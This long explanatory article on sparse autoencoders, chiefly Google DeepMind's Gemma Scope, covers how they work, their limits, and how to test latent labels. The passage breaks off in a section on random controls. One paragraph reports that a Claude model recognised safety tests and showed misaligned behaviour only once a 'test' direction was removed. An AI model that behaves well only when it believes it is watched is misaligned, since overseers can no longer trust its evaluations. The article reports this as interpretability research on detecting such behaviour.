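# What feature studies with Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders on small open models can still show

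## What Gemma Scope is and why its use came into question

Gemma Scope is a free collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma, Google's family of small open language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the numbers inside a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope to name each direction and so tell what the model represents as it processes a given word. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first collection, for the Gemma 2 models, on 31 July 2024. Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, came out in December 2025.

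The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation. In 2024 much of that field was working on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the team that had built Gemma Scope, reported that SAEs had performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical task, and that the team was cutting back its research on them. The tools stayed online, and the second suite is larger than the first. What a study using them can still establish depends a good deal on what it claims. Understanding why requires knowing what an SAE computes.

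### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which has 3,584 entries in Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma models are transformers, in which every token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. By the last layer, the vector contains whatever the model needs to predict the next token.

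SAE research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers. If there is a direction for French, an activation has a large component along it when the model is processing French and almost none otherwise. The activation on a word in a French contract would then be the sum of some amount of the French direction, some amount of a legal direction, and a few others. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for the second suite, cites a growing body of work in which such sums approximate many activations well. It also lists the search for features that are not linear at all as an open problem, so the assumption has decent support but known gaps.

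Interpreting a model's neurons one at a time may not work, since early studies found some that seemed to have several unrelated functions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata retells the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, the network has more concept directions than dimensions. Examining individual neurons won't find those directions, so researchers have to train something to separate them.

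### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The activation x is a list of n numbers. The SAE has M latents, where M is much larger than n, ranging from about 16,000 in the narrower Gemma Scope dictionaries to about a million in the widest. Each latent is one entry in the dictionary, with a fixed direction dⱼ and a strength zⱼ that depends on the token. McDougall and colleagues give the full computation, which follows in slightly simpler notation.

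The encoder gives every latent a raw score. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix W and adds a learned offset b:

u = Wx + b

A rule called JumpReLU then compares each score with a threshold θⱼ, which training sets separately for each latent:

zⱼ = uⱼ if uⱼ > θⱼ, and zⱼ = 0 otherwise

The list z is the sparse code. Nearly all its entries are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain, with c a constant vector:

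x̂ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Training keeps every dⱼ at length one, so zⱼ is simply how far the reconstruction goes in that direction.

Suppose three latents, A, B and C, have scores of 5.1, 0.8 and 2.3, each has a threshold of 1, and every other latent falls below its own threshold. JumpReLU keeps A at 5.1 and C at 2.3 and sets B to zero. The threshold determines which latents are on without changing the strength of those that are. The reconstruction is 5.1 times A's direction, plus 2.3 times C's, plus the constant. The older plain ReLU removes only negative scores, so it would have kept B at 0.8.

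Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following sum small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the latents that are on, and λ sets the price of each. The average of that count over many tokens is L0, the number by which people usually describe how sparse an SAE is. The two terms pull against each other. With λ at zero the SAE could use thousands of latents to copy the activation almost perfectly, and nobody could read the result. With λ very high the code is short and leaves a lot out. (A count moves in jumps and so gives training no slope to follow, which is why the makers use an approximate gradient for the thresholds. For Gemma Scope 2 they also replaced the plain count with a penalty on the squared distance from a chosen L0, so that they could aim for a particular value.)

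This loss rewards sparse, accurate codes and does not refer to concepts. Researchers have to test separately whether the resulting directions match anything a person would recognise or anything the model itself uses.

McDougall and colleagues measure how much the code leaves out in two ways. One is the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The other is how much worse the language model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A higher L0 or a wider dictionary improves both measures but has little effect on the automated interpretation score, which is how well a language model can predict where a latent fires when given only the latent's description. They also note that researchers have not agreed on any reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

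Inserting an SAE into a model can raise its loss by an amount that looks minor on a linear scale but reflects a good deal of lost ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream left a model predicting about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the curve needed to convert loss into computing power is hard to get right. The estimate is therefore a rough extrapolation, and it concerns SAEs that are now two years old.

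### The two releases

The first suite has more than 400 SAEs in its main release. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B model, at three sites per layer: the attention output, the MLP (feed-forward) output, and the residual stream. Almost all are for base models, which have had no chat training. DeepMind added some for the chat version of the 9B model, but trained them on ordinary web-style text laid out as user prompts. Smith and colleagues later suspected that this training had missed features specific to conversation.

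Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* covers ten models: Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters, each in a base and a chat version. Every layer of every model has SAEs at the same three sites. Every layer also has transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation, where an SAE only rewrites one activation. These all come in two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and at two levels of sparsity. At four depths in each model there is a wider choice, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents. McDougall and colleagues give the layers, counting from zero:

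| Gemma 3 size | Layers with the wider choice | Multi-layer tools |
|---|---|---|
| 270M | 5, 9, 12, 15 | crosscoder, cross-layer transcoder |
| 1B | 7, 13, 17, 22 | crosscoder, cross-layer transcoder |
| 4B | 9, 17, 22, 29 | crosscoder |
| 12B | 12, 24, 31, 41 | crosscoder |
| 27B | 16, 31, 40, 53 | crosscoder |

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several layers at once, in this case the four in the table. A cross-layer transcoder does what a transcoder does, but across all of the model's layers. DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes.

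Three changes in training matter when comparing results across the suites. First, the chat SAEs now start from the base-model SAEs and continue training on real conversations, with prompts from two public datasets and replies from the Gemma models. Second, an added penalty discourages latents that fire all the time, and a strong version of it can remove every latent active on more than a tenth of tokens. Third, the SAEs use Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary, and each successively larger part, to give a usable reconstruction by itself. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property, such as beginning with S, doesn't fire on a particular S-word because a more specific latent fires instead. A reader who trusts the general latent's label would then conclude that the word lacks that property.

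The makers suggest residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 latents and a medium L0 of 30 to 60 for finding latents connected with a behaviour, or for steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output). These SAEs exist only at the four depths in the table, since the full-depth sets come with either a small or a large L0. For circuit work, the makers suggest the transcoders with a "skip connection", an extra linear path from input to output. They note that users may have to settle for 16,000 latents because the computation needed for tracing grows so quickly.

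*Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented a model from the next Gemma generation on 3 June 2026, but the August 2026 version of Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation still covers only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. SAEs for Gemma 4 are available from outside Google. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, includes a Matryoshka SAE for layer 30 of the 31B model, but the set is far from covering every layer and model size. For most purposes, a Gemma Scope study in late 2026 therefore examines a model at least one generation old.

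### Why DeepMind cut back

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, if such features exist, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against them. Smith and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard problems later, SAEs should already be useful on a task that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and should perform competitively with well-built alternatives. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in user prompts. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, did clearly better than the SAE-based detectors on kinds of prompt that were absent from training.

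The team said this was disheartening, but that this alone would not have changed its direction. Other groups had found much the same with other kinds of probing, with unlearning (making a model lose specific knowledge) and with steering. Most successes that came with a proper comparison were in narrow settings, with concepts as simple as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern programmers use). The team could conclude little from any single failure, since the task might have been a bad fit. The team changed direction because clear wins were so hard to find for a method that so many people had worked on.

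The strength of an inference from scarcity depends on how thorough the search was, and Smith and colleagues grant that nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs best. But they had other reasons for doubt. A latent's weak activations often make no sense under its label, and absorption distorts what latents stand for. If you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, some of the latents that activate will not quite fit their descriptions. For a longer list of flaws, they refer readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Later work by other researchers raised the separate concern that SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values score almost as well on standard tests as fully trained ones.

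The team stopped prioritizing research on understanding and improving SAEs. It turned to comparing models before and after fine-tuning, and to studying models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. Smith and colleagues guessed that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and they did not expect transcoders or crosscoders to be a "gamechanger" soon, or perhaps ever. But they planned to keep using SAEs. They expected them to help explore puzzling failures in a model when one does not know what to look for, and had already used SAE latents to find accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. They also saw promise in using SAEs to audit models and suggest hypotheses about labelled text. They thought future SAE research should address particular flaws instead of pursuing a better trade-off between error and L0. They cited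 Matryoshka training as a good example, and Gemma Scope 2 included it nine months later.

### What the laboratories did next

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues described the team's new direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had dropped the goal of completely reverse-engineering a network. It would instead choose safety problems in current models and measure progress on a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. It would try the simplest methods first (prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning) and build new ones only when those failed.

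Their retrospective on SAEs is blunter than the March post. They think the team made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by tracking the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, because nobody could say what a given improvement in it would make possible. They had learned more from a few practical tests. They conclude that SAEs are a powerful way to discover things nobody had thought to look for, but that building a dataset works better for someone who already knows what they want to study.

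The example they discuss at length comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. They had made the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This is one case on one model, but people had hoped SAEs would supply cleaner directions for this kind of job.

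Gemma Scope 2 came out less than three weeks later, on 19 December. In their announcement, McDougall and colleagues repeat that fundamental SAE research remains a low priority at DeepMind and offer the suite as something the wider community may find useful. They say they are less excited about new SAE architectures, and their list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which to measure SAEs against simple baselines and checking how robust claims about the meaning of latents are. The public announcement by Google DeepMind (2025) is more hopeful about what others might do with the tools, such as auditing AI agents and developing interventions against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy.

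Anthropic, whose researchers did much to make SAEs popular, has moved in a similar direction. Its chief executive, Amodei, had described the goal as something like a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down and because real incidents of misbehaviour need investigating. These reasons concern urgency, whereas DeepMind's complaint was that SAEs kept losing to simpler methods. Anthropic had not dropped SAEs either, and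 its *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June, include new work on them by researchers who call them a valuable tool.

In the autumn of 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, raised a more basic challenge, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. In the old image model that had seemed so tangled, ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in language models are sparse too, and that short descriptions predict their behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less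 well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Cammarata calls the larger thesis a working hypothesis, and it is only weeks old. If it holds, the argument that researchers need a learned dictionary fails, and anyone using Gemma Scope would have to explain what its latents offer beyond the model's own neurons.

### Six kinds of claim

Much of the confusion about what SAE studies show comes from treating similar-sounding statements as if they meant the same thing. Suppose a student finds a latent in Gemma 3 4B that is active on questions about drug doses, and labels it with that description. A latent together with its description is called a feature. The student could then make any of six claims about this feature.

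- *The latent fires on questions about drug doses.* This is a claim about what text a latent fires on. It concerns the dictionary and the text, and could be true even if the model made no use of that direction. It could also be false in dull ways, for instance if the latent fires on any number followed by "mg".

- *Gemma's activations contain the information that a question is about drug doses.* Here the claim is that information is present: some detector can recover it from the activations. It asks little of the model. The words of the question contain the same information, and a model can carry it along without ever acting on it.

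- *Gemma has drug doses as a concept of its own.* Now the student says that the model has the concept as a unit, one thing in its internal vocabulary. A detector can succeed without this by combining many smaller clues. Smith and colleagues were left with exactly this doubt about harmful intent: either the model has no such unit and the probe had mixed many concepts together, or the unit exists and the SAE failed to learn it.

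- *Gemma relies on this feature when it decides to add a warning.* That the model uses something is a causal claim. It predicts that the warnings will change if someone changes the feature and leaves the rest alone.

- *Gemma has no feature for the patient's age*, or *these five latents are everything that bears on the warning.* Both say that something is absent or that a list is complete, and both run into the leftover error x − x̂, which belongs to no latent. McDougall and colleagues also point out that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture. A failed search may therefore only show that the dictionary was too small.

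- *Language models represent drug doses in this way.* With this the student claims that the finding holds in other models. The evidence so far comes from one layer of one 4-billion-parameter model. The claim might fail in the 12B version or in Gemma 4, and the frontier models that most safety questions concern are much larger and reason at length before they answer.

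## Finding a latent and testing its label

Before a student can claim that a latent fires on questions about drug doses, they have to find it among as many as a million others, describe it, and check the description on text that wasn't used to write it. People often skip the check. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues observe in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that most work on interpreting SAEs looks mainly at the examples on which a latent fires most strongly.

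### Choosing the SAE

A claim about how an assistant answers its users calls for a chat model and the SAEs that go with it. Besides the width of 262,000 latents already mentioned, McDougall and colleagues recommend one of about 65,000 on the model card for the 4B chat version. Their "small" L0 is 10 to 20 and their "large" one 60 to 150. These are targets, and the configuration file that comes with each SAE gives the exact figure. (The card's loading example asks for layer 12, which is not one of the four layers in that folder, so check the name before copying it.)

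The layer is harder to choose, because information moves between tokens from one layer to the next. Chanin and colleagues found that after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, attention has already moved information about a word's first letter from the word's token to the position where the model will answer. A student who looks only at the word's token in a later layer may therefore find a latent that has little effect on the answer. Trying several layers and token positions takes little compute.

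Their paper is also useful for choosing L0, because it uses a task with known answers, identifying which letter a word begins with. For each letter, they took the Gemma Scope latent closest to a linear probe for that letter and measured its precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of correct cases on which it fires). Latents tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. The best balance was at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but it varied so much between letters that they warn against treating any value as the optimum. No SAE performed as well as the probe. These results suggest that a higher L0 is worth trying if a latent doesn't fire on obvious examples, and a lower one if it fires on unrelated text.

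### Collecting prompts and ranking latents

The student next writes two sets of prompts, say fifty questions about drug doses and fifty prompts on other subjects. Any other difference between the sets will also affect the ranking. If the second set is small talk, the top latent may be one for medicine, for numbers or for the letters "mg". Smith and colleagues' harmless prompts included questions and their harmful ones didn't, so one of the latents that best separated the two sets was one that responded to question marks. A better second set for the drug doses would include both medical questions unrelated to doses and sentences about the milligrams of salt in a soup.

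A prompt has many tokens, so the student first reduces a latent's strengths on it to one number, usually the maximum or the mean. The score for latent j is then a difference between two averages:

Dⱼ = (average zⱼ on dose questions) − (average zⱼ on the other prompts)

A latent that averages 6.0 on the dose questions and 0.4 on the others has a difference of 5.6. A latent with a strength of 60 on only five of the fifty dose questions and zero everywhere else has a difference of 6.0, so it ranks higher. It therefore helps to list the share of prompts on which each latent fires next to its difference. Smith and colleagues also tried picking latents with a penalised regression and got similar results, so the simple difference is good enough for a first pass. With so many latents and so few prompts, some latents will separate the sets by luck, so the student should hold back some prompts to check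 the top-ranked ones.

Sometimes no single latent stands out because the SAE has divided the concept among several, which researchers call feature splitting. In one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". To detect splitting, they train a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raises the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they count the concept as split. Adding a second latent made a clear difference for "L" but not for "N". This kind of splitting does little harm as long as the student checks more than the top-ranked latent.

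### Reading the dashboard

Neuronpedia's dashboard for each latent shows the text snippets on which the latent fires most strongly and the output tokens that its direction makes more or less likely. McDougall and colleagues' demonstration on the site covers safety-related features in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. They recommend that newcomers start with the older Gemma 2 demonstration because it is easier.

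The top snippets are a poor sample of what a latent does. If a latent fires on 20,000 tokens in a text collection and the dashboard shows twenty snippets, the student sees only the strongest 0.1 percent of activations and misses the weak ones, where labels tend to fail. A latent whose top snippets all concern drug doses may fire weakly on any mention of medicine, or on text with no visible connection to either. To find where the label stops fitting, the student can read samples from several bands of activation strength, including the lowest. The student can then restrict the claim to activations above that strength, as long as every later count uses the same cut-off.

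The dashboard also shows only text on which the latent fires, so it leaves out dose questions on which the latent doesn't fire, however many there are.

### Writing a label and scoring it

The label should be as narrow as the examples allow. Labels written by language models tend to be too broad, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) provides some indirect evidence of this. Tian, Tian and Hu gave a language model examples of texts that activate a latent and had it write similar ones. When they also gave the model an automatic description of the latent, the new texts activated the latent less often. They suspect that the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise.

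Automated scoring tests a label by how well a language model can use it to predict the latent's activity. In Smith and colleagues' version, the model first sees strong examples, examples from each band of activation strength, and random text on which the latent doesn't fire, then writes an explanation. It then gets a fresh mixture of unlabelled sequences and estimates, in coarse steps, the highest strength the latent reaches in each. The score is the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true strengths, which depends only on how well the two rankings agree. In a simpler version, the model predicts only whether the latent fires. Paulo and Belrose (2025) used this version in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, with 100 active and 100 inactive sequences per latent, on SAEs with 32,000 latents. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the latents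 scored below 0.62.

To judge a whole SAE, researchers usually average the scores of its latents, counting each latent once. Smith and colleagues also weight each score sⱼ by pⱼ, the share of tokens on which the latent fires:

plain average = (1/M) Σⱼ sⱼ

weighted average = Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ pⱼ

They explain why with a deliberately useless SAE. Suppose it has 131,072 latents for activations with 3,584 entries, the size in Gemma 2 9B. Of these latents, 3,584 fire on every token and copy the activation in a form nobody can read, and each of the rest fires on one particular pair of words. If the word-pair latents score 1 and the others 0, the plain average is 0.97. But on any token, 3,584 unreadable latents fire and at most about one readable latent does, so the weighted average is below 0.001. Someone who types a sentence and looks at the active latents will see almost only unreadable ones.

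Smith and colleagues saw no clear pattern across their SAEs with plain averages, but with weighted averages, interpretability fell as L0 rose for nearly every SAE type. The latents that fired most often were the hardest to interpret. They are unsure whether these latents are faults or represent something real that nobody has managed to interpret. Weighting doesn't change the score of a single latent, but a report should still give the latent's firing rate alongside its score.

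A label can get a high score even if the latent has poor recall, because the test sequences where the latent doesn't fire are chosen at random, and very few random sequences are about drug doses. If the latent fires on half of all dose questions, the test will include plenty of questions from that half and hardly any that the latent misses.

There are other reasons not to rely on the score. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data scored higher in many settings. Choosing the training activations for diversity instead of at random raised the score in 79% of matched comparisons but made the reconstruction worse. The partly random SAEs mentioned earlier also score well.

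### Testing the label on fresh text

To estimate recall, the student needs new dose questions that vary in everything the label does not mention, such as the drug, the unit, the language and the number format. If the latent fires on "500 mg" but not on "two tablets", the label should probably refer to units. To estimate precision, the student needs near misses (like the salt in the soup) and a lot of ordinary text.

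Tian and colleagues automated part of this test by measuring a latent's sensitivity, which is how reliably it fires on text similar to the text that already activates it. For each latent, they searched 2 million tokens and took 15 examples, the ten strongest and five more sampled with a preference for stronger ones. They cut each example to the firing token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts similar to these examples. They scored sensitivity as the share of the new texts on which the latent fired.

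They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents drawn at random, 2,061 passed their filters. Most of these did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24.

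To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had simply written bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The samples were small, with 62 generated texts and 24 real ones, but the raters found only one of the 62 unrelated to the examples, so bad imitation can't explain much of the result.

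About 6% of well-labelled latents had poor sensitivity, but the true share is probably higher, because the filters removed latents that fire too rarely to yield 15 examples and latents that need more context than a short snippet. In SAEs of this width, they removed 79% of all latents. A latent for deception might well need several sentences of context. The test is also mild, because the new texts closely resemble the old ones. A latent that fires on lies in detective stories could have a sensitivity of 1.0 and still not fire on any fraudulent invoice. The student could discover this only by testing varied examples of their own.

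Larger SAEs also had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents, and from 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Among SAEs of the same width, sensitivity was higher in those with a higher L0.

### How a latent comes to miss cases

Feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs, is the best-understood cause of low recall. Chanin and colleagues traced an example in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 fires on words that begin with S and has an F1 score of 0.81, so anyone browsing its examples would label it "starts with S". But it does not fire on "short", and latent 1085 fires on the various spellings of that word instead.

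The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.) But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 would have, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched latent 1085 off, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped far more than when they switched off any other latent. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the S component from the latent's direction before switching it off, so the "short" latent had been supplying the information that the word starts with S.

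The training loss rewards this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", so that the activation on "short" is s + t. An SAE with one latent for each needs both of them to rebuild it. If the second latent's direction points along s + t instead, that latent can do the job alone while the general one stays off. The reconstruction is equally good, and the penalty falls by the price of one latent every time "short" appears. Chanin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for SAEs that pay for the total strength of their latents. Suppose a general feature occurs without the specific one on a share p₁ of tokens and together with it on a share p₂, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Then

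expected penalty = p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

which falls steadily as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. More training will not remove a fault that the loss rewards.

Absorption can also be partial. In a toy model where the general feature varied in strength, the latent for that feature fired at 1.00 when the feature occurred alone and at 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. Some weak activations may therefore be small corrections to what another latent supplies, and no label will explain them in isolation.

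Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general latents don't fire at all and one other latent clearly dominates. They measured absorption on spelling, where categories nest neatly, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for harmful requests. But absorption could occur there too, because it requires only a general concept with common special cases. A student can look for it by checking which other latents fire strongly on the prompts where the chosen latent failed.

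### The same search in another SAE

Another check is to run the same prompts through an SAE of a different width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, mostly with GPT-2. They classed a latent in a larger SAE as new if its cosine similarity to the closest direction in a smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding a new latent to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, while adding one with a close counterpart made it worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

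Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The pattern held between two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 33,000 latents, but the similarity threshold for a close match was nearer 0.4.

A wider SAE adds concepts but also tends to combine them, with one latent for blue squares where a smaller SAE has one for blue and one for squares. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,000 latents to see whether they would break down into parts. The latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The parts accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right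 latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Leask and colleagues found no width that gives a complete list of indivisible units, and they advise choosing the width to suit the task. The width therefore belongs next to the label in a report.

Even SAEs of the same width can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. The SAEs shared 30% of their latents on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, and 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000 each. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared latents had good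 labels. For example, a latent for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations scored 0.87 and had no counterpart in the other SAE.

Plain ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents on. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, but those were ReLU SAEs, most of them small, and the matching was looser. How stable Gemma Scope's latents are is still an open question. DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the original collection from the same seed, so agreement between two of them may partly reflect the shared start.

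A student could train a second SAE with a new seed, but it would need plenty of data. On Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its latents, under strict matching, with one trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens the share was 29%, although reconstruction was already very close to that of the full version. A second SAE trained on too little data would therefore differ from the original even with the same seed.

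How worrying this is depends on what the unshared latents contain. Ghosh and colleagues cite follow-up work by Gerasimov and others in which the seed-dependent latents carried little of the signal and lay in small subspaces that did recur between runs. On that account, two SAEs trained with different seeds find much the same region but divide it into different latents.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two models that turn text into vectors for search. About 70% of the directions at size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, and common features were more likely to persist. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26 to 59% of directions matched. In some cases, a general latent that had broken up at medium widths came back at large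 ones. The break-up disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, so part of what people call splitting may come from setting L0 too low. These results seriously challenge the view that SAE features are unstable. But Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions to get the matching figures, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's, and their models are not chat models like Gemma. I expect the common latents in Gemma Scope to be fairly stable and the rare ones, which safety researchers often want, to be much less stable.

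### How far Matryoshka training helps

Most of these numbers come from SAEs without the Matryoshka training that DeepMind adopted for Gemma Scope 2. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compared Matryoshka training with the otherwise similar BatchTopK method at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Matryoshka training reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, and the average number of latents needed to represent a first letter from three to one. However, the reconstruction explained 70% of the variance in the activations, down from 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

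The gain is large and the drawback small, at least on spelling. But Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width in Matryoshka SAEs as well, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. A student using Gemma Scope 2 can worry less about absorption than Chanin and colleagues had to, but still needs to test labels on fresh text.

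### When the property is rare

Suppose the student has done all this for a latent labelled "deception". It fires on 80% of deceptive texts and on 2% of other texts. On a test set that is half deceptive, about 98% of its firings are correct, which looks excellent. Now suppose that in real use one text in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 texts:

| | Latent fires | Latent silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
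| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All | 2,078 | 97,922 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,078 firings are correct, or about 4%. The latent is the same as before, and only the mixture of texts has changed. Even if the latent is labeled "deception", its firing on a transcript is weak evidence that the transcript contains deception.

For half of its firings to be correct, the latent can fire on at most 0.08% of other texts. A few dozen contrasting prompts are too few to establish a rate that low. Even if the latent fired on none of 1,000 ordinary texts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence, and then only about one firing in five would be correct. The test therefore needs a lot of ordinary text, which should come from the setting where someone plans to use the latent. The student can also raise the cut-off, which removes false alarms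 but misses some real cases, and must then measure both rates again on new text.

Inspection this careful supports a claim like this one, with invented numbers: "At layer 17 of the 4B chat model, in the SAE with 262,000 latents and medium L0, this latent fired at a strength above 3 on 46 of 50 new questions about drug doses, on 4 of 50 other medical questions and on 11 of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts." Inspection alone supports nothing stronger than such a description of the text on which one latent fires.

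## Controls with random dictionaries and random models

Even an accurate label can be weak evidence of what Gemma learned, because a latent unrelated to that learning might have fitted the same prompts just as well. Before drawing conclusions from 46 hits out of 50, the student needs to know how well a random baseline would have scored, which depends on whether they randomize the dictionary or the model.

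| Control | What becomes random | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which prompts count as positive | The match is luck, from searching so many latents |
| Random directions | Every direction in the dictionary | Any set of directions would have done as well |
| Frozen baseline | Part of an SAE, held at or near its random starting values while the rest trains | Learning that part of the dictionary adds nothing |
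| Random-model baseline | The language model's weights, with a new SAE trained on the result | The structure comes from the text and owes nothing to the model's training |

Passing one of these controls doesn't guarantee passing another. Smith and colleagues' question-mark latent, for example, would pass a label-shuffling control because their two sets of prompts really did differ.

### The best of 16,384 meaningless scores

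Suppose the student ranks latents by AUROC, the chance that a latent activates more strongly on a random dose question than on a random prompt from the other set, where guessing gives 0.5. The dictionary has 16,384 latents and each set has 50 prompts. The best latent reaches 0.73, which looks like a modest success.

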